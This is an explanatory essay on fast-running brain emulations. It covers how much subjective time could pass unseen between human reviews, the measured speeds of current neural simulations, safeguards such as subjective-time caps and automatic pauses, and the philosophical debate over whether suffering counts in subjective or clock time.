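# Limits on subjective time and automatic pauses for brain emulations that run faster than real time

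## Fast brain emulations and why human review falls behind

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to produce that brain's behaviour. Nobody has yet built one of a mouse or a human. An emulation would run as fast as its computer allowed, which could be much faster than a living brain. At a thousand times real time, it would go through nearly three years in a single day. If it could suffer and something went wrong just after the last researcher left for the evening, it could have spent well over a year in distress by morning. Limits on subjective time and automatic pauses would guard against this by stopping the run without waiting for a person to notice a problem.

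### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as its target from the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation must also produce those outputs by going through the same internal causal steps as its target, at some chosen level of biological detail.

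A language model trained on one person's diary, for example, may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so if the model is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none.

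The web edition of the survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists the requirements for a minimal brain emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons and a range of cell types, follow an accurate map of the synapses (a connectome), use neuron models at least as detailed as single firing points, and run on the timescale of neuronal spikes. The last requirement is useful for measuring emulated time, the time that has passed inside the model. A simulator advances in small steps of biological time, so its step counter gives the emulated time, as opposed to the clock time that passes in the room where the computer stands.

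Current models fall short of faithful emulation even for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues describe worm models that reproduce basic behaviours and fruit-fly models that predict activity in the circuits for feeding and grooming; work on mice and humans remains at the proof-of-concept stage. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a fly-brain model driving a virtual body, which its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described as "very much a work-in-progress". Two weeks after the announcement, a preprint reported that a network based on a worm's connectome had steered the body of a digital fly (covered in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*), which makes lifelike movement poor evidence of an emulation.

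After a run of online stunts with fly connectomes, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. A connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out, among other things, the exact strength and delay of each synapse. An emulation that might spend a year in distress overnight does not exist yet.

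### Why an emulation might suffer

The case for taking that machine seriously rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. If pain is a pattern of causes and effects in a brain, software that reproduces the pattern should reproduce the pain. Many people who work on the question lean this way. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, the median respondent put the probability that computers could in principle have subjective experience at 90%. In written answers, some respondents named brain emulation as a route. But only 66 people answered, and possibility in principle is little evidence that any given program has experience.

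The main reason to doubt that emulations would be conscious is that consciousness may need the biological material itself. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) reports a version of this argument from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum. Experience may arise from the way the brain converts information between electrical and chemical form, and that conversion may require our particular neural hardware. If so, an emulation would have to copy the brain below the level of the neuron to have any chance of being conscious. Stevan Harnad, a professor at the Université du Québec à Montréal, went further and told the Harvard Political Review that simulated animals could never think or feel.

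Watching an emulation can't settle which of these views is right, because a faithful emulation would behave like the original either way. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) therefore proposed the principle of assuming the most: researchers should assume that an emulated system could have all the mental properties of the original, and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse, for example, would get the consideration due to a mouse. According to BioEdge's account of the paper, *Great suffering software!*, virtual mistreatment would be just as wrong as real mistreatment in a laboratory.

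Sandberg responds to the sceptic by recommending caution. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he predicted that people would probably never agree on whether software can suffer, and that there would be no easy way to prove it. His "better safe than sorry" approach is to give the emulated animal virtual painkillers or leave the pain system out.

This argument rests on the consequences of being wrong and does not refute Mandelbaum or Harnad. Sparing an emulated mouse pain is a minor inconvenience to the researcher if the mouse feels nothing, but failing to spare it is torment if it feels what a mouse feels. The argument weakens as the precautions become more burdensome, and leaving out the pain system could spoil any study of a brain that relies on it. A pause takes some computer time and causes some delay, so even a fairly firm sceptic could accept one.

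### Humane endpoints and the shared clock

Anyone who followed Sandberg's rule would have to give emulations the protections that laboratories give live animals. One of these is the humane endpoint, a point fixed in advance at which researchers stop an experiment or take an animal out of it to spare the animal further suffering. In a tumour study, the endpoint might be a certain tumour size or loss of body weight. When a mouse reaches it, the staff treat or kill the mouse, even if they don't have all the data they wanted.

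An endpoint requires a visible sign and someone to see it. The second requirement gets little attention in an animal house because time passes at the same rate for the mouse and the technician. Many illnesses in mice take hours or days to develop, so a technician who checks once a day, and more often when an animal is close to the endpoint, will usually catch the decline without much delay.

Run the same mouse as a fast emulation and the sign still appears at the same emulated hour. The technician is at lunch.

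A false alarm is much less serious with an emulation than in an animal study, because staff can halt the emulation, save its state and start it again later. In an animal study, stopping at the endpoint often means killing the animal, so there is some reason not to stop too early.

### How much time passes unseen

The size of the problem depends on two quantities. The speed ratio, k, is emulated time divided by clock time, so k = 1,000 means a thousand emulated seconds for every second in the room. The other quantity is T, the clock time between one human review and the next. Unreviewed time is the emulated time that passes in that interval:

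unreviewed time = k × T

At k = 1,000, an engineer who gets an alarm, logs in, works out what has happened and stops the run within ten minutes has responded well by most standards, but 10,000 emulated minutes, or about seven days, have passed. If the alarm goes off at five in the afternoon and nobody comes in until nine the next morning, the sixteen-hour delay becomes 16,000 emulated hours, or nearly two years.

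| Speed ratio (k) | Ten-minute response | Sixteen-hour night | Weekend (64 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 16 hours | 2.7 days |
| 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 6.7 days | 27 days |
| 1,000 | 6.9 days | 1.8 years | 7.3 years |
| 100,000 | 1.9 years | 183 years | 731 years |

These calculations are illustrative, and no existing emulation runs at such speeds. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even simplified models of mammalian brains are hard for today's computers to run in real time.

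The formula also gives the schedule that a human reviewer would have to keep. At k = 1,000, matching one daily check on a live mouse would mean checking an emulated mouse every 86 seconds, day and night. Catching trouble within an emulated hour would mean checking every 3.6 seconds. T has to be measured until the program stops, so a reviewer who reads the logs for twenty minutes while the run continues adds about two emulated weeks.

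Unreviewed time is an upper limit on how much distress could go unseen, and the actual amount may be far lower. If distress starts at a random moment between two reviews and lasts until the second, it will fill half the interval on average. Most intervals may contain none. An emulated year also may not feel like a year, since felt duration could differ from both emulated and clock time. Philosophers disagree about which of the three should count.

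### Ten million years in under two

A thought experiment takes the same arithmetic much further. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) ask whether developers could make an AI system safe without mistreating it, if the system has moral interests. Their main case is Emma, a human brain emulation that the fictional company OpenMind builds around 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers.

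Emma begins as an incoherent average of many brains. Her mental life comes to resemble dreaming or psychosis after the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, and she thinks coherently after another million or so. OpenMind then works to control her goals. Human engineers remain involved, but the process is largely automated. Once the overseers mark a pattern of thought as a problem, software adjusts her neural parameters until the pattern disappears. The methods include repeatedly inducing stress, anxiety or fear whenever the unwanted thought comes up. The engineers also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals hold. This stage lasts about 10 million subjective years, or just under two objective years. A later round of tests on many copies adds roughly 10 billion subjective years.

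Bradley and Saad do not give the speed of a single run. Dividing the 10 million subjective years by the clock time gives a little over 5 million subjective years per clock year, but that is the combined rate of all runs. One Emma at k = 5 million would produce it, and so would 5,000 Emmas running in parallel at k = 1,000. A ten-minute delay lasts about 95 subjective years for the single fast Emma and about a week for each of the 5,000 slower ones, which also adds up to about 95 years. One hint that the total consists of many runs is that Emma's performance drops sharply after about a hundred subjective years without a reset. If no run lasts longer than that, 10 million years requires at least 100,000 runs, in sequence or in parallel.

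No staff could watch all of this. A reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would have about 4,000 hours for the whole stage, or one hour for every 2,500 years of Emma's life. If a thousand reviewers split the work, each would still have to cover two and a half years per hour.

OpenMind could monitor Emma for the brain states that go with pain in humans, but that might not help much either. Bradley and Saad point out that for much of her training she is in states well outside the normal human range, where the neuroscience may not apply. They add that the company has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than to prevent suffering. That would remain true however fast review became, and it is a reason not to let the developer alone choose the warning signs.

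Bradley and Saad say the story is an illustration, not a forecast. Their argument does not require certainty that Emma is conscious. They hold that, on present evidence, it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that she has interests comparable to a human's, and that even a 1% chance means OpenMind must justify what it does to her.

High speed strengthens this argument. At k = 1,000, if an emulation spends an unwatched night wholly in distress and there is only a 1% chance that it can feel anything, the expected suffering is still nearly a week. Some readers will distrust any calculation that multiplies a small probability by a large harm. Bradley and Saad grant that expected value need not decide everything, but they also observe that people would never accept a risk of this size from an airline.

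### What the rules now require

No law, research guideline or laboratory protocol appears to limit how much subjective time a brain emulation can spend running, in total or in distress. Sandberg's principle is a published proposal, not a binding rule. Chomanski quotes the philosopher John Basl, who wrote in 2013 that research on artificial consciousness, unlike animal research, had no oversight designed to protect its subjects. That evidence is old and indirect, but no later rule seems to have added such oversight.

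Extending the present animal rules would only partly fill the gap. Chomanski notes that the main American statute, the Animal Welfare Act, leaves out the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and emulated ones might be left out too. He also finds little solid evidence that ethics review boards protect research subjects. For emulated humans, he would prefer competing agencies that the emulations could hire themselves. Emulated animals cannot hire anyone, so he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a careless laboratory, but the suit would come months after the harm in clock time, and at k = 1,000 each month is more than eighty subjective years. Who would be liable for those years is a separate legal question.

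Four safeguards could act sooner. A subjective-time cap limits how long a run may last or stay in distress, measured in emulated time. A pause trigger halts the run automatically when a condition is met. That condition might be a distress marker, a measurable pattern of activity or behaviour that researchers take as a sign of suffering. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run's whole state, from which staff can restart it. A rollback returns the run to an earlier checkpoint and discards what has happened since. The fourth safeguard is human review, which works best once the run has stopped, because no emulated time passes while the reviewer reads.

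## How fast neural simulations run now and what limits them

Neuroscientists usually give the speed of a simulation as its real-time factor, which is the clock time the run takes divided by the model time it covers. Model time is the time shown by the simulation's step counter, whether or not the model qualifies as an emulation. The speed ratio k is the inverse of the real-time factor. If a computer takes a twentieth of a second to simulate one second of brain activity, the real-time factor is 0.05 and k is 20. When k is below 1, the model runs slower than real time.

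Measured speeds of neural simulations range from about 0.03 times real time for a detailed model of a mouse's cortex to 10,000 times real time for a small network on analogue chips. No simulation of a whole mammalian brain is known to run anywhere near a thousand times real time.

### One simulation cycle

Most of the fast models use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each has a voltage that rises when input arrives and otherwise leaks away. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage resets. The program advances all the neurons together in small steps, often 0.1 milliseconds of model time.

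Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, divide the work into a cycle of four phases:

1. **Update.** Each processor core advances its own neurons and notes which of them have fired.
2. **Collocate.** The cores pack the new spikes into buffers, ready to send.
3. **Communicate.** The cores exchange the buffers.
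4. **Deliver.** Each core looks up which of its neurons a spike should reach, and adds the strength of the synapse to that neuron's input at the moment the spike is due.

A core can simulate its neurons independently only for as long as the shortest synaptic delay in the network, because after that a spike from another core may change what they do next. If that delay is 0.1 milliseconds, the cores have to stop and exchange spikes 10,000 times for every second of model time.

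### Why moving data takes longer than arithmetic

Updating an integrate-and-fire neuron takes only a few operations. Delivering its spike takes longer, because the spike may go to thousands of other neurons whose data are scattered across the computer's memory, and the processor takes much longer to fetch those data than to do the arithmetic on them.

At the scale of a human brain, simulations spend almost all their time moving data rather than doing arithmetic. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 run of a network with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The run sustained 24.4 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second, about 1% of the processors' theoretical peak.

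Sending spikes between computers also uses the network inefficiently. The average message in this simulation was 357 bytes, but the links need messages of several kilobytes to work at full capacity. Sent one by one, 357-byte messages would use about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues therefore bundle messages going the same way and send some before they are due. The whole program ran between 59% and 262% faster than it did with standard communication software, with no change to the arithmetic.

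Storing the synapses also takes a lot of memory. Feng and colleagues avoid much of this storage by regenerating each synapse from a random seed whenever a spike has to cross it. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. The method works only if the synapses never change, so the simulated network can't learn.

The paper gives the scale and efficiency of the run but not the amount of model time it covered, so readers can't calculate the run's k from the published figures. Headlines about simulations with as many neurons as a human brain may also leave out speed, which is a separate achievement from size.

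### The race to simulate a square millimetre of cortex

The best record of speed comes from a much smaller network. In 2014 Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published a model of the circuitry under one square millimetre of the cortex's surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Each neuron has a realistic number of connections, which makes the model hard to run and therefore useful as a benchmark.

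*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) traces the gains in speed that followed. At first, one second of model time took several minutes to simulate. By 2018 the fastest system needed a little under two seconds. SpiNNaker, a computer designed at the University of Manchester for simulating neurons, reached real time in 2019. In 2023 neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 boards of reprogrammable chips, reached 20 times real time.

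In October 2026, Schöfmann and colleagues at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany raised the record to 22.7 times real time, so simulating a day of activity in the circuit takes about an hour. They used four commercial Graphcore chips designed for machine learning. Each of the 5,888 cores has its own small, fast memory, so the data it needs is close by. Delivering the spikes took the largest share of the time and updating the neurons the smallest. The timed runs did not copy the spikes out of the chips, which anyone monitoring the network would have to do.

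Using eight chips instead of four slowed the simulation to 15.6 times real time at best, because the spikes had farther to travel. The cores also have to wait for the busiest one. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that in one step of the fastest setup, an average program thread handles fewer than three active synapses, while the busiest handles about 18.

The field is aiming for 100 times real time. At that speed, the computer has one microsecond to finish each step of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. An older network link takes five microseconds to deliver a message, and a modern one takes half a microsecond, according to Senk and colleagues. Graphics processors are slowed by the time needed to start routines on the chip. One leading program must start four small routines at every step, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds, which alone limits the program to about 10 times real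 time. Senk and colleagues still think 100 times real time is plausible on specialised chips if the present trend continues.

Researchers want such speeds because learning changes synapses over hours or days, and they can't try many ideas if they have to wait days for each result. They can therefore have a reason to raise k without intending to give an emulation a long unwatched life.

### A fly brain that slows down when it is busy

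A benchmark gives one number for k, but k may differ in a real run. The clearest evidence comes from *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025), which ran a model of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, on 12 Loihi 2 chips. Intel designed these chips to send a message only when a neuron fires, so they do little work when few neurons are firing.

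In the main test, Wang and colleagues stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar, and only about 0.3% of the brain's neurons became active. One second of model time took 53.76 milliseconds to simulate, which makes k about 19. Lengthening the time step from 0.1 to 1 millisecond cut the run time to 12.40 milliseconds and raised k to about 81. The longer step reduced precision, because a synaptic delay of 1.8 milliseconds and a recovery period of 2.2 milliseconds both had to be rounded to 2 milliseconds.

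They then made every neuron fire at random at a set average rate, and weakened the synapses so that activity couldn't grow uncontrollably. The table gives the clock time for one second of model time and the speed ratios calculated from it.

| Activity across the brain | Clock time, 0.1 ms steps | k, 0.1 ms steps | k, 1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar test (about 0.1 spikes per second) | 0.054 s | 19 | 81 |
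| 0.5 spikes per second | 0.189 s | 5.3 | 10 |
| 2 spikes per second | 0.464 s | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 5 spikes per second | 0.948 s | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 spikes per second | 1.748 s | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 40 spikes per second | 5.793 s | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The same brain model on the same chips ran more than 100 times slower in the busiest condition than in the quietest. The longer time step helped a great deal when the network was quiet but hardly at all when it was busy, which suggests that processing spikes took up nearly all the time in the busy network.

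The background firing was artificial and unlike the activity of any fly's brain, but activity in real brains also varies. *High-Energy Motion Activates Nearly All Neurons in Fruit Fly Brain, Study Finds* (Simons Foundation, 2024) reports that the whole fly brain becomes more active when the insect moves vigorously, and that something similar happens in mice. On hardware like Loihi 2, an emulation would probably slow down when the emulated fly started to run. How much k varies also depends on the machine. On Brian 2, a conventional simulator, raising the firing rate from 0.5 to 40 spikes per second increased the clock time only from about 10 seconds to 14.

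A limit on unreviewed time can fail if k changes during the run. Suppose a technician measures k at about 1 while the network is busy and sets a timer to stop the run after an hour. If the network then goes quiet and k rises to 19, 19 hours of model time will pass in that hour. Multiplying k by T gives the correct model time only if k stays constant or is an average over the whole interval.

The step counter avoids the problem, because the difference between two readings, multiplied by the length of a step, gives the emulated time that has passed even if the computer's speed varied. The log must also record the length of a step, since a million steps amount to 100 seconds at 0.1 milliseconds each but 1,000 seconds at 1 millisecond each.

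### Small analogue chips and a slow mouse cortex

Much higher speeds are possible with circuits that physically imitate neurons, because a computer then doesn't have to calculate the neurons' behaviour. BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University, gives each neuron its own analogue circuit, whose voltages change in the same way as a real neuron's but far more quickly. Senk and colleagues put its speed at 10,000 times real time. For an emulation running at that rate, a sixteen-hour night would last about 18 years.

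So far, though, only a scaled-down version of the cortical benchmark fits on a second-generation chip, BrainScaleS-2. Each chip has 131,072 synapses, and Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full circuit, which represents one square millimetre of cortex, would need more than 2,000 chips. An analogue circuit also has no steps to count, so an overseer would have to calculate the emulated time from the elapsed clock time and the circuit's speed.

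Adding biological detail slows simulations down. In November 2025, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The model has nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments to capture activity along its branches. The Allen Institute's Anton Arkhipov told GeekWire that one second of model time took up to 32 seconds to simulate, and that much smaller models with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

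Here k is about 1/32, so a sixteen-hour overnight run would simulate half an hour of cortical activity. A technician who checked the running model once a day would see it every 45 minutes of simulated time, more often than anyone sees a laboratory mouse. Whether slowness makes suffering any less bad is a separate question. The model is detailed, but it lacks plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond), and a detailed representation of sensory input. Arkhipov also cautioned GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong.

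Nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation needs. If integrate-and-fire neurons are enough, the Jülich result gives a fair idea of what current hardware can do with a small piece of brain. If the branches of each neuron matter, the Fugaku result is the better guide, and that simulation would have to run about 32,000 times faster to reach k = 1,000 for a mouse cortex.

### How fast a human emulation might run

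The best-known estimate for humans is the economist Robin Hanson's conjecture, in *The Age of Em* (2016), that a typical person in an economy of emulated people would run about a thousand times faster than a biological human.

Neurons take milliseconds to respond, whereas electronic circuits switch in a tiny fraction of a microsecond. A brain also does a vast number of things at once, so a computer can divide the work among many processors. Hanson therefore expects that doubling the hardware would roughly double the speed over a wide range. An emulated year would then cost about the same whether it took a year or a morning to run, and employers with urgent work would choose the faster run. Beyond some speed, going faster would become expensive.

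BrainScaleS supports the first part of the argument by showing that a circuit can imitate a simple neuron at 10,000 times biological speed. The evidence on sharing the work is mixed. Eight chips were slower than four in Jülich, but the simulated circuit was small enough to fit on four. In Feng and colleagues' human-scale simulation, four times as many computers gave almost four times the speed. When they simulated half the brain on the same machine, the last doubling of hardware gave only about one and a half times the speed, because the communication could no longer all take place during the calculation. So there is a ceiling, as Hanson supposed, but without a figure for k we can't tell from these results whether it lies above or below a thousand times real time.

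Communication delays between computers make it look difficult to run an emulation 1,000 times faster than real time (k = 1,000) on present machines. At that speed, each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time has to finish in 0.1 microseconds, but a single hop between computers on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds, or more than ten steps. Many spikes could still arrive on time, because signals between distant parts of a brain take a while to arrive anyway. In Feng and colleagues' model, the average delay is about 76 steps, but the shortest is one. Neurons with very short delays between them would have to be simulated on the same chip or very close to it.

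Better hardware may remove these obstacles, and Hanson was writing about a future economy, not about LineShine. His thousandfold speedup is a reasonable figure to plan for, but no measurement yet supports it for a simulation the size of a human brain.

An emulation's surroundings can also limit its speed. An emulation that sees through a real camera or moves a real robot has to run at the speed of the physical world, so it gains nothing from a high k. Long unwatched stretches are therefore a danger mainly for emulations that have a virtual environment or none.

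### The fly-brain demonstrations of 2026

The simulations that caught the public's attention in 2026 were of flies. In March, a video from Eon Systems showed a virtual fly walking and feeding, and some coverage treated it as an upload. Tangermann's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* repeated the company's claim to have simulated 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections.

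Eon itself claims less. Its brain model came from work that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, as did the network that Wang and colleagues put on Loihi 2. Eon acknowledged that the model uses integrate-and-fire neurons, not neurons with realistic shapes, and relies on inferences about their neurotransmitters. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the dispute, reports that the details made neuroscientists object more strongly, and that some of them accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

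Shiu's model is simple even by the standards of the field, and it includes no learning. As Mineault explains, every neuron has the same threshold and the same time constants. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. Surprisingly, the model still predicts quite well which neurons become active when a fly tastes sugar.

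In September, Google Research and the Janelia research campus released the connectome of a male fly. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which makes it much easier to connect a simulated brain to a body. Within weeks there were hundreds of demonstrations, including some in which simulated flies appeared to play video games.

One hobby project, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), simulates all 166,700 of the fly's neurons on a home computer. A webcam supplies the vision, the motor neurons drive a small walking machine, and the machine's movements feed back into the fly's sense of balance. The simulation runs at 0.23 times real time on an ordinary processor and 1.46 times real time on a graphics card.

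Mineault says most of the demonstrations lack even that much of a loop from the senses to movement and back. One played the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its developer said it had overtrained on a single track and made little use of its visual input. In others, the developers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could have learned the task with almost any network underneath. Mineault concludes that the flies are not conscious, and argues that people have taken a partial wiring diagram, filled the gaps with guesses and trained something else to do the clever part.

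The usual reason for thinking that such a network might feel something is the functionalist argument, which applies to software that reproduces the causal workings of a brain. These programs leave out most of those workings, so the argument doesn't apply to them, although this doesn't prove that they feel nothing.

Some people were still uneasy. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that the virtual fly was being tortured. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) wrote of "a nagging feeling of wrongness" about the games, although he thought the connectome was unlikely to be sentient and didn't want the experiments to stop. At 1.46 times real time, a fly left running overnight on a personal graphics card goes through about 23 hours of simulated time. That is much shorter than a fly's life, but anyone can download the connectome for free and run it at home, where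 no laboratory's rules apply.

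## Whether suffering should be measured in subjective or clock time

A limit measured in emulated time treats ten emulated minutes of pain as equally bad at every speed. Those minutes take 0.6 seconds of clock time at a thousand times real time, and five hours at one-thirtieth of real time, which is close to the speed of the Fugaku mouse cortex simulation. If clock time is what makes a long pain worse than a short one, a ten-minute limit would stop the fast emulation after almost no suffering but let the slow one suffer for five hours.

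### The principle of subjective rate of time

Most writers who prefer subjective time start from a principle that Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) proposed in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload, their word for an emulation made from a scanned brain, that runs a thousand times faster than the original and watches the world through a video camera. While a dropped coffee mug falls, the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails, because each second of clock time lasts about 17 minutes for the upload.

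If a court sentenced this upload to four years in prison, four calendar years could be millennia for the prisoner, while four subjective years would pass in a couple of days. If the upload and a human were both in pain and a doctor could treat only one at a time, each second of delay would seem to mean more suffering for the upload. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that when the duration of an experience matters in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They call this the principle of subjective rate of time and acknowledge that they do not argue for it.

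*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) relies on the principle in asking how digital minds might get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, with enough hardware, a humanlike digital mind could think at least thousands of times faster than a person. If it lives thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, they count the thousands of years. They discuss the benefits of a longer life, but the same measure applied to pain would count one bad night as years of suffering. They support the principle only by citing Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so it still lacks an argument.

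Schukraft (2020), in *The Subjective Experience of Time*, uses comparisons between animals to argue that suffering should be measured in subjective time. From their nervous systems, behaviour and senses, he estimates that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans. If two animals receive shocks of the same voltage and one feels more pain, the shock was worse for that animal. We therefore already measure a pain's intensity from the animal's point of view. The badness of a pain is its intensity multiplied by its duration, and Schukraft sees no reason to measure duration differently.

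The analogy supports less than Schukraft needs. The strength of the shock corresponds to its length, and everyone agrees that a pain which outlasts the shock is bad until it stops. We could still time that pain with a stopwatch. Schukraft needs the further claim that a sensation can have a length of its own, different from the one on the stopwatch. He puts the chance of morally relevant differences between species at about 70%.

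### Four durations of one pain

An emulated pain has a judged duration and a felt duration, in addition to its emulated time and clock time. The judged duration is how long the emulation later estimates the pain lasted, which might be fifteen minutes for a pain that lasted ten emulated minutes. The felt duration is how long the pain feels while it is happening, and no instrument measures it.

Judged duration is the easiest measure to set aside. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen 2025, *Noûs*) describes someone who has six minutes of pain but always believes, both during it and afterward, that it lasted five. Her mistaken belief does not reduce her suffering. Judged and felt duration also differ in experiments. In studies the paper cites, people's reports that time was dragging or flying had no relation to their estimates of how long a sound lasted, at least for sounds of up to half a minute.

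Bostrom and Yudkowsky use "subjective time" to mean something closer to emulated time than to felt duration. They write that a stimulant may make someone's thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed than really has. But the brain's basic computations probably still run at their usual speed, so the rate of subjective time has hardly changed. A faster computer speeds up all the computations together, which the step counter records. An argument that felt duration doesn't matter could therefore be sound without refuting their principle.

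Observers in relative motion disagree about how long an event takes, so Mogensen measures clock time as proper time, the time that an ideal clock travelling with the sufferer would show. All observers agree on proper time. For an emulation, it is the time shown by a clock beside the computer.

### What felt duration might be

One theory is that felt duration depends on how fast we think relative to the speed of the events we perceive. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips use it to explain why time seems to slow down in accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour recalled that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. Our thoughts speed up in danger while the events around us don't, and on this theory we experience the mismatch as time slowing down.

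Under this theory, an upload watching a real mug fall would find the world very slow. In a virtual world that runs at the same speed as its brain, however, time would feel normal at any k, because thoughts and events would keep their usual ratio. Mogensen accepts that fast emulations would probably not feel time dragging. To compare them with us, he takes whatever makes time feel slow within one person, such as the amount of thinking per clock minute, and asks whether its normal level differs between minds. At k = 1,000, that level would be a thousand times higher in the emulation than in us.

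A rival theory divides experience into frames, like a film. People watching a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, which suggests that the visual system takes samples. According to the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme, we experience each frame as one unit of time, so an event that fills more frames feels longer. Some animals may have faster frames than we do. Humans stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes a second, but the pied flycatcher, a small bird, still sees the flicker at more than twice that rate. An emulation would have the same number of frames per emulated minute at every speed, but the number per clock minute would rise with k.

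The two theories may explain different things. *Subjective Duration*, a 2013 draft paper by the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, describes an experiment in which people were dropped from a platform while looking at a display that alternated slightly too fast to read normally. If fear had given them more frames per second, they should have been able to read it. They remembered their own fall as much longer than other people's but still couldn't read the display, so a higher frame rate is a poor explanation of why time seems to slow down in accidents.

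Lee's own view is more radical. He denies that any inner measure exists by which one stream of consciousness could be longer than another. He imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second tone sounds as long to Slowly as a two-second tone does to Quickly, although neither of them hears it wrongly. He thinks experience consists of "atoms", each of which presents a short stretch of events all at once, and Slowly's atoms present the tone as longer. On this view, an hour of pain is only a series of atoms, and the series has no felt length of its own. Beyond the atoms, there is only the sufferer's impression, on looking back, of how long the pain lasted, and that impression may change later or never form.

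This leads Lee to conclude that five minutes of steady pain and fifteen minutes of the same pain do not differ in any way intrinsic to the experience, which he admits is strange. Each moment of the shorter pain can be matched with the moment three times as far into the longer one, and every matched pair feels exactly alike. The two pains are then intrinsically the same if the reading on a clock is no part of what pain is like. Lee warns that nearly every theory of what matters relies on quantities of pain. If he is right, a limit in clock time is as hard to justify as a limit in emulated time, since both assume that more minutes of pain are worse.

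### Mogensen's case against felt duration

Mogensen thinks the phrase "felt duration" is too vague for our intuitions about it to be strong evidence. He therefore takes what each theory says felt duration consists in, and asks instead whether that makes a pain worse.

Mogensen begins with the speed of thought. He compares two people who have equally intense pain for the same clock time, one of whom thinks faster relative to the events around her. He sees no reason why this alone should make her pain worse. Racing thoughts may make it worse indirectly, by fixing her attention on the pain or increasing her dread, but then the pain is more intense, and he is comparing pains of equal intensity.

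One could object that a list of firing neurons also sounds unimportant, yet we would still care about pain if it turned out to consist of firing neurons. Mogensen replies that we know what pain is like before we hear any theory of it, whereas felt duration is so elusive that we need a theory to understand what we are talking about. If felt duration then turns out to be something trivial, on his view we should take that seriously.

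Mogensen challenges the idea that more frames of pain amount to more pain with the example of a mind whose experience flows continuously. Someone counting its frames would have to say that it has none, infinitely many, or just one for each unbroken stretch of consciousness. If each stretch counts as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for this mind than one second, provided that it was unconscious before and after. So a frame can't be the basic unit of suffering, and anyone who measures suffering in frames has to explain why dividing the same pain into more of them makes it worse.

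Finer frames may record brief peaks that coarser ones would average out. Some philosophers think that badness rises more steeply than intensity. If it rose with the square of intensity, for example, a pain that alternated equally between 2 and 8 would have an average badness of 34, against 25 for a steady pain at 5. But a pain that never varies has no peaks, so this can't show that more frames are always worse.

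Consciousness might also be intermittent, with each burst of pain lasting x milliseconds and followed by y milliseconds of nothing. If time feels slow when the bursts come closer together, and each burst is as long as before, then pain fills more of every minute. That would be worse, but once the gaps have closed, the total has grown by a factor of 1 + y/x, which is 2 if bursts and gaps are equally long, and no further increase in speed can add to it. Mogensen also observes that this explanation still measures suffering in clock time, because the pain is worse only in the sense that it fills more clock time.

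The flicker theory gives no reason to think that a faster emulation suffers more per clock second. A computer that runs everything k times faster shortens the painful bursts as well as the gaps between them, so the same fraction of each clock second is painful at every speed.

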